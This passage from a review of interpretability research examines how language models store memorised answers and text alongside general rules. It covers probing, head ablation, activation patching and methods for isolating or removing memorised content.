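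The overlap alone is weak evidence. Any circuit for a sum has to read the digits and pass them to the last position, so two circuits would share many connections even if they stored their answers quite differently. The memorisation circuit in the addition model also included a very large share of all the connections, and a circuit that includes most of the network will contain nearly any other circuit.

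A better test used the questions about people. The model needs to identify the middle person (Drew in the example) to answer a new question, but it could in principle recall a memorised wrong answer directly from the question. Du and colleagues trained probes to identify the middle person from the hidden states, then removed the directions the probes used, repeating this until new probes failed. The model became much less likely to give the memorised answer, especially when they did this at layer 2, though the effect on new questions was greater. As a control, they removed other directions.

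The model must use more than the middle person to recall a wrong answer. By the study's counts, each combination of a middle person and a second relationship occurs in about 20 questions, all with the same correct answer. To distinguish an exception among the 20, the model also needs the first person or the first relationship. This helps explain why recall survived the removal better than reasoning did. It also makes the effect of the removal less certain, because the first person and first relationship together determine the middle person. The directions that the researchers removed may therefore have also carried information about the first person and first relationship, which even a simple lookup would need.

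Switching off attention heads produced a similar pattern. In the questions about people, disabling any of the important heads hurt reasoning badly and recall more mildly. In the addition problems, disabling the heads that read the first digits damaged correct addition most. Disabling the heads that read the second digits affected addition only slightly but hurt recall about as much as disabling the first group did. Du and colleagues took this to mean that recall draws on many parts of the input, so no single part is indispensable.

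### Small shifts in existing neurons

Du and colleagues also found what memorising had changed in the addition model by comparing the final model with a copy saved before it memorised the wrong answers. Individual MLP neurons had kept their general role but acquired exceptions. For example, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564, was originally 2.07. After the model memorised the wrong answer, 6108, that activation fell to 0.18, although the neuron still responded to most other sums in those ranges. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics".

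They tested this by patching activations from the earlier copy into the final model, one MLP layer at a time. In the upper layers, this sharply reduced the model's preference for the memorised answers but had little effect on new sums. Patching activations from a different sum into those layers did more damage to both. This confirmed that the layers also matter for correct addition, so the same neurons serve both the rule and the memorised exceptions.

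The activations from the earlier copy may also have pushed the final model towards the right answer, as with Dankers and Titov's layer swaps. But the result shows that researchers can selectively suppress a memory even when the model uses the same neurons for memorisation and generalisation. They suppressed a change in how the neurons respond, so switching off the whole neurons would probably have damaged addition too.

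Noisier responses of this kind might also contribute to the greater activation diversity that Bansal and colleagues found in networks trained on shuffled labels, although Du and colleagues did not measure it.

### Memories that stay apart

A model can store facts it learned in fine-tuning but be unable to reason with them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new biomedical and academic facts, such as that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets this gene. They then asked questions that combined two facts, such as which drug targets the genes active in embryos. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that combined them.

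To test whether the facts were in the wrong place, they copied the hidden state of the key term (here "embryo") from one layer to another while the model processed the same question. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones helped most, raising accuracy to 50.4%. Copying the hidden state of an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4%. The 50.4% figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked the layers that worked best. They also tried a training method that makes the middle layers resemble a later one. Without any copying, it nearly doubled accuracy on such questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in two LLaMA models.

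A model can therefore store a fact without making it available to the layers that combine facts. Du and colleagues found that memorised wrong answers depend on intermediate results of reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because recalling a stored answer can depend on those results even if the answer can't be used in further reasoning.

Developers can also try to keep memorised text separate from general abilities from the start of training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a method that reserves a pool of neurons for memorisation. Each training text activates its own fixed selection from the pool, so that details of the text collect there and the developer can remove them later. The method resembles the example-tied dropout that Maini and colleagues used on images. In experiments on simple children's stories, it isolated repeated texts in models of various sizes, but it worked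 less well when half of the repetitions got a different selection of neurons. This could be a serious problem on web text, where a standard licence may appear in thousands of slightly different versions. A model that can keep the two separate when trained to do so may also still mix them in ordinary training.

### Which results are compatible

Several of these results fit together if a memory is an addition to a general mechanism. On this account, the model first computes the answer the rule gives, and an extra change spread over existing neurons then replaces it. The activations would differ between memorised and inferred answers, mostly in later layers, as Huang, Fu and colleagues found. Removing the change would restore the correct answer, as it did for most of the mislabelled pictures in Merullo and colleagues' experiment. The circuits for memorisation and generalisation would overlap,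 as they did in Du and colleagues' models.

On this account, researchers could remove a model's memories and keep the rule, but removing the rule would also damage the memories. The steering results offer some support, since in all four tests it was easier to switch a model from memorising to generalising than the reverse. This evidence is only suggestive, because a memorised answer has to match one particular association and may be easier to disrupt than to produce. Fartale and colleagues report that each ability survives the loss of the other's components, which would count against the account, but their data are too limited to settle the question.

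The account probably also depends on whether a model learns the rule before it memorises. Du and colleagues' models had learned the rule before they memorised any exceptions, so the memories could build on the rule's mechanism. In grokking the rule comes later, so the early memories can't depend on it. Du and colleagues mention grokking as a counterexample to the order they observed, but did not test whether memories formed that early use separate parts of the model.

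It also does not carry over easily to verbatim text, because a random phone number, unlike a wrong sum, has no right answer for the model to compute and then override. The model's memory of the number could at most build on general knowledge of how phone numbers look and how sentences continue. Huang, Yang and Potts argued for something similar when they found that recall of memorised passages is entangled with general language ability.

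Merullo and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because OLMo-2 memorised its passages during ordinary pre-training. Their edit removed much of the model's recitation while preserving its logical reasoning. The passages may still be in the weights, however. When the researchers shifted the prompts, the edited model could reproduce an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6, and they don't claim to have removed the memories completely. The edit also impaired arithmetic and factual recall, so nobody has yet separated memorised text from everything else that such a model knows.
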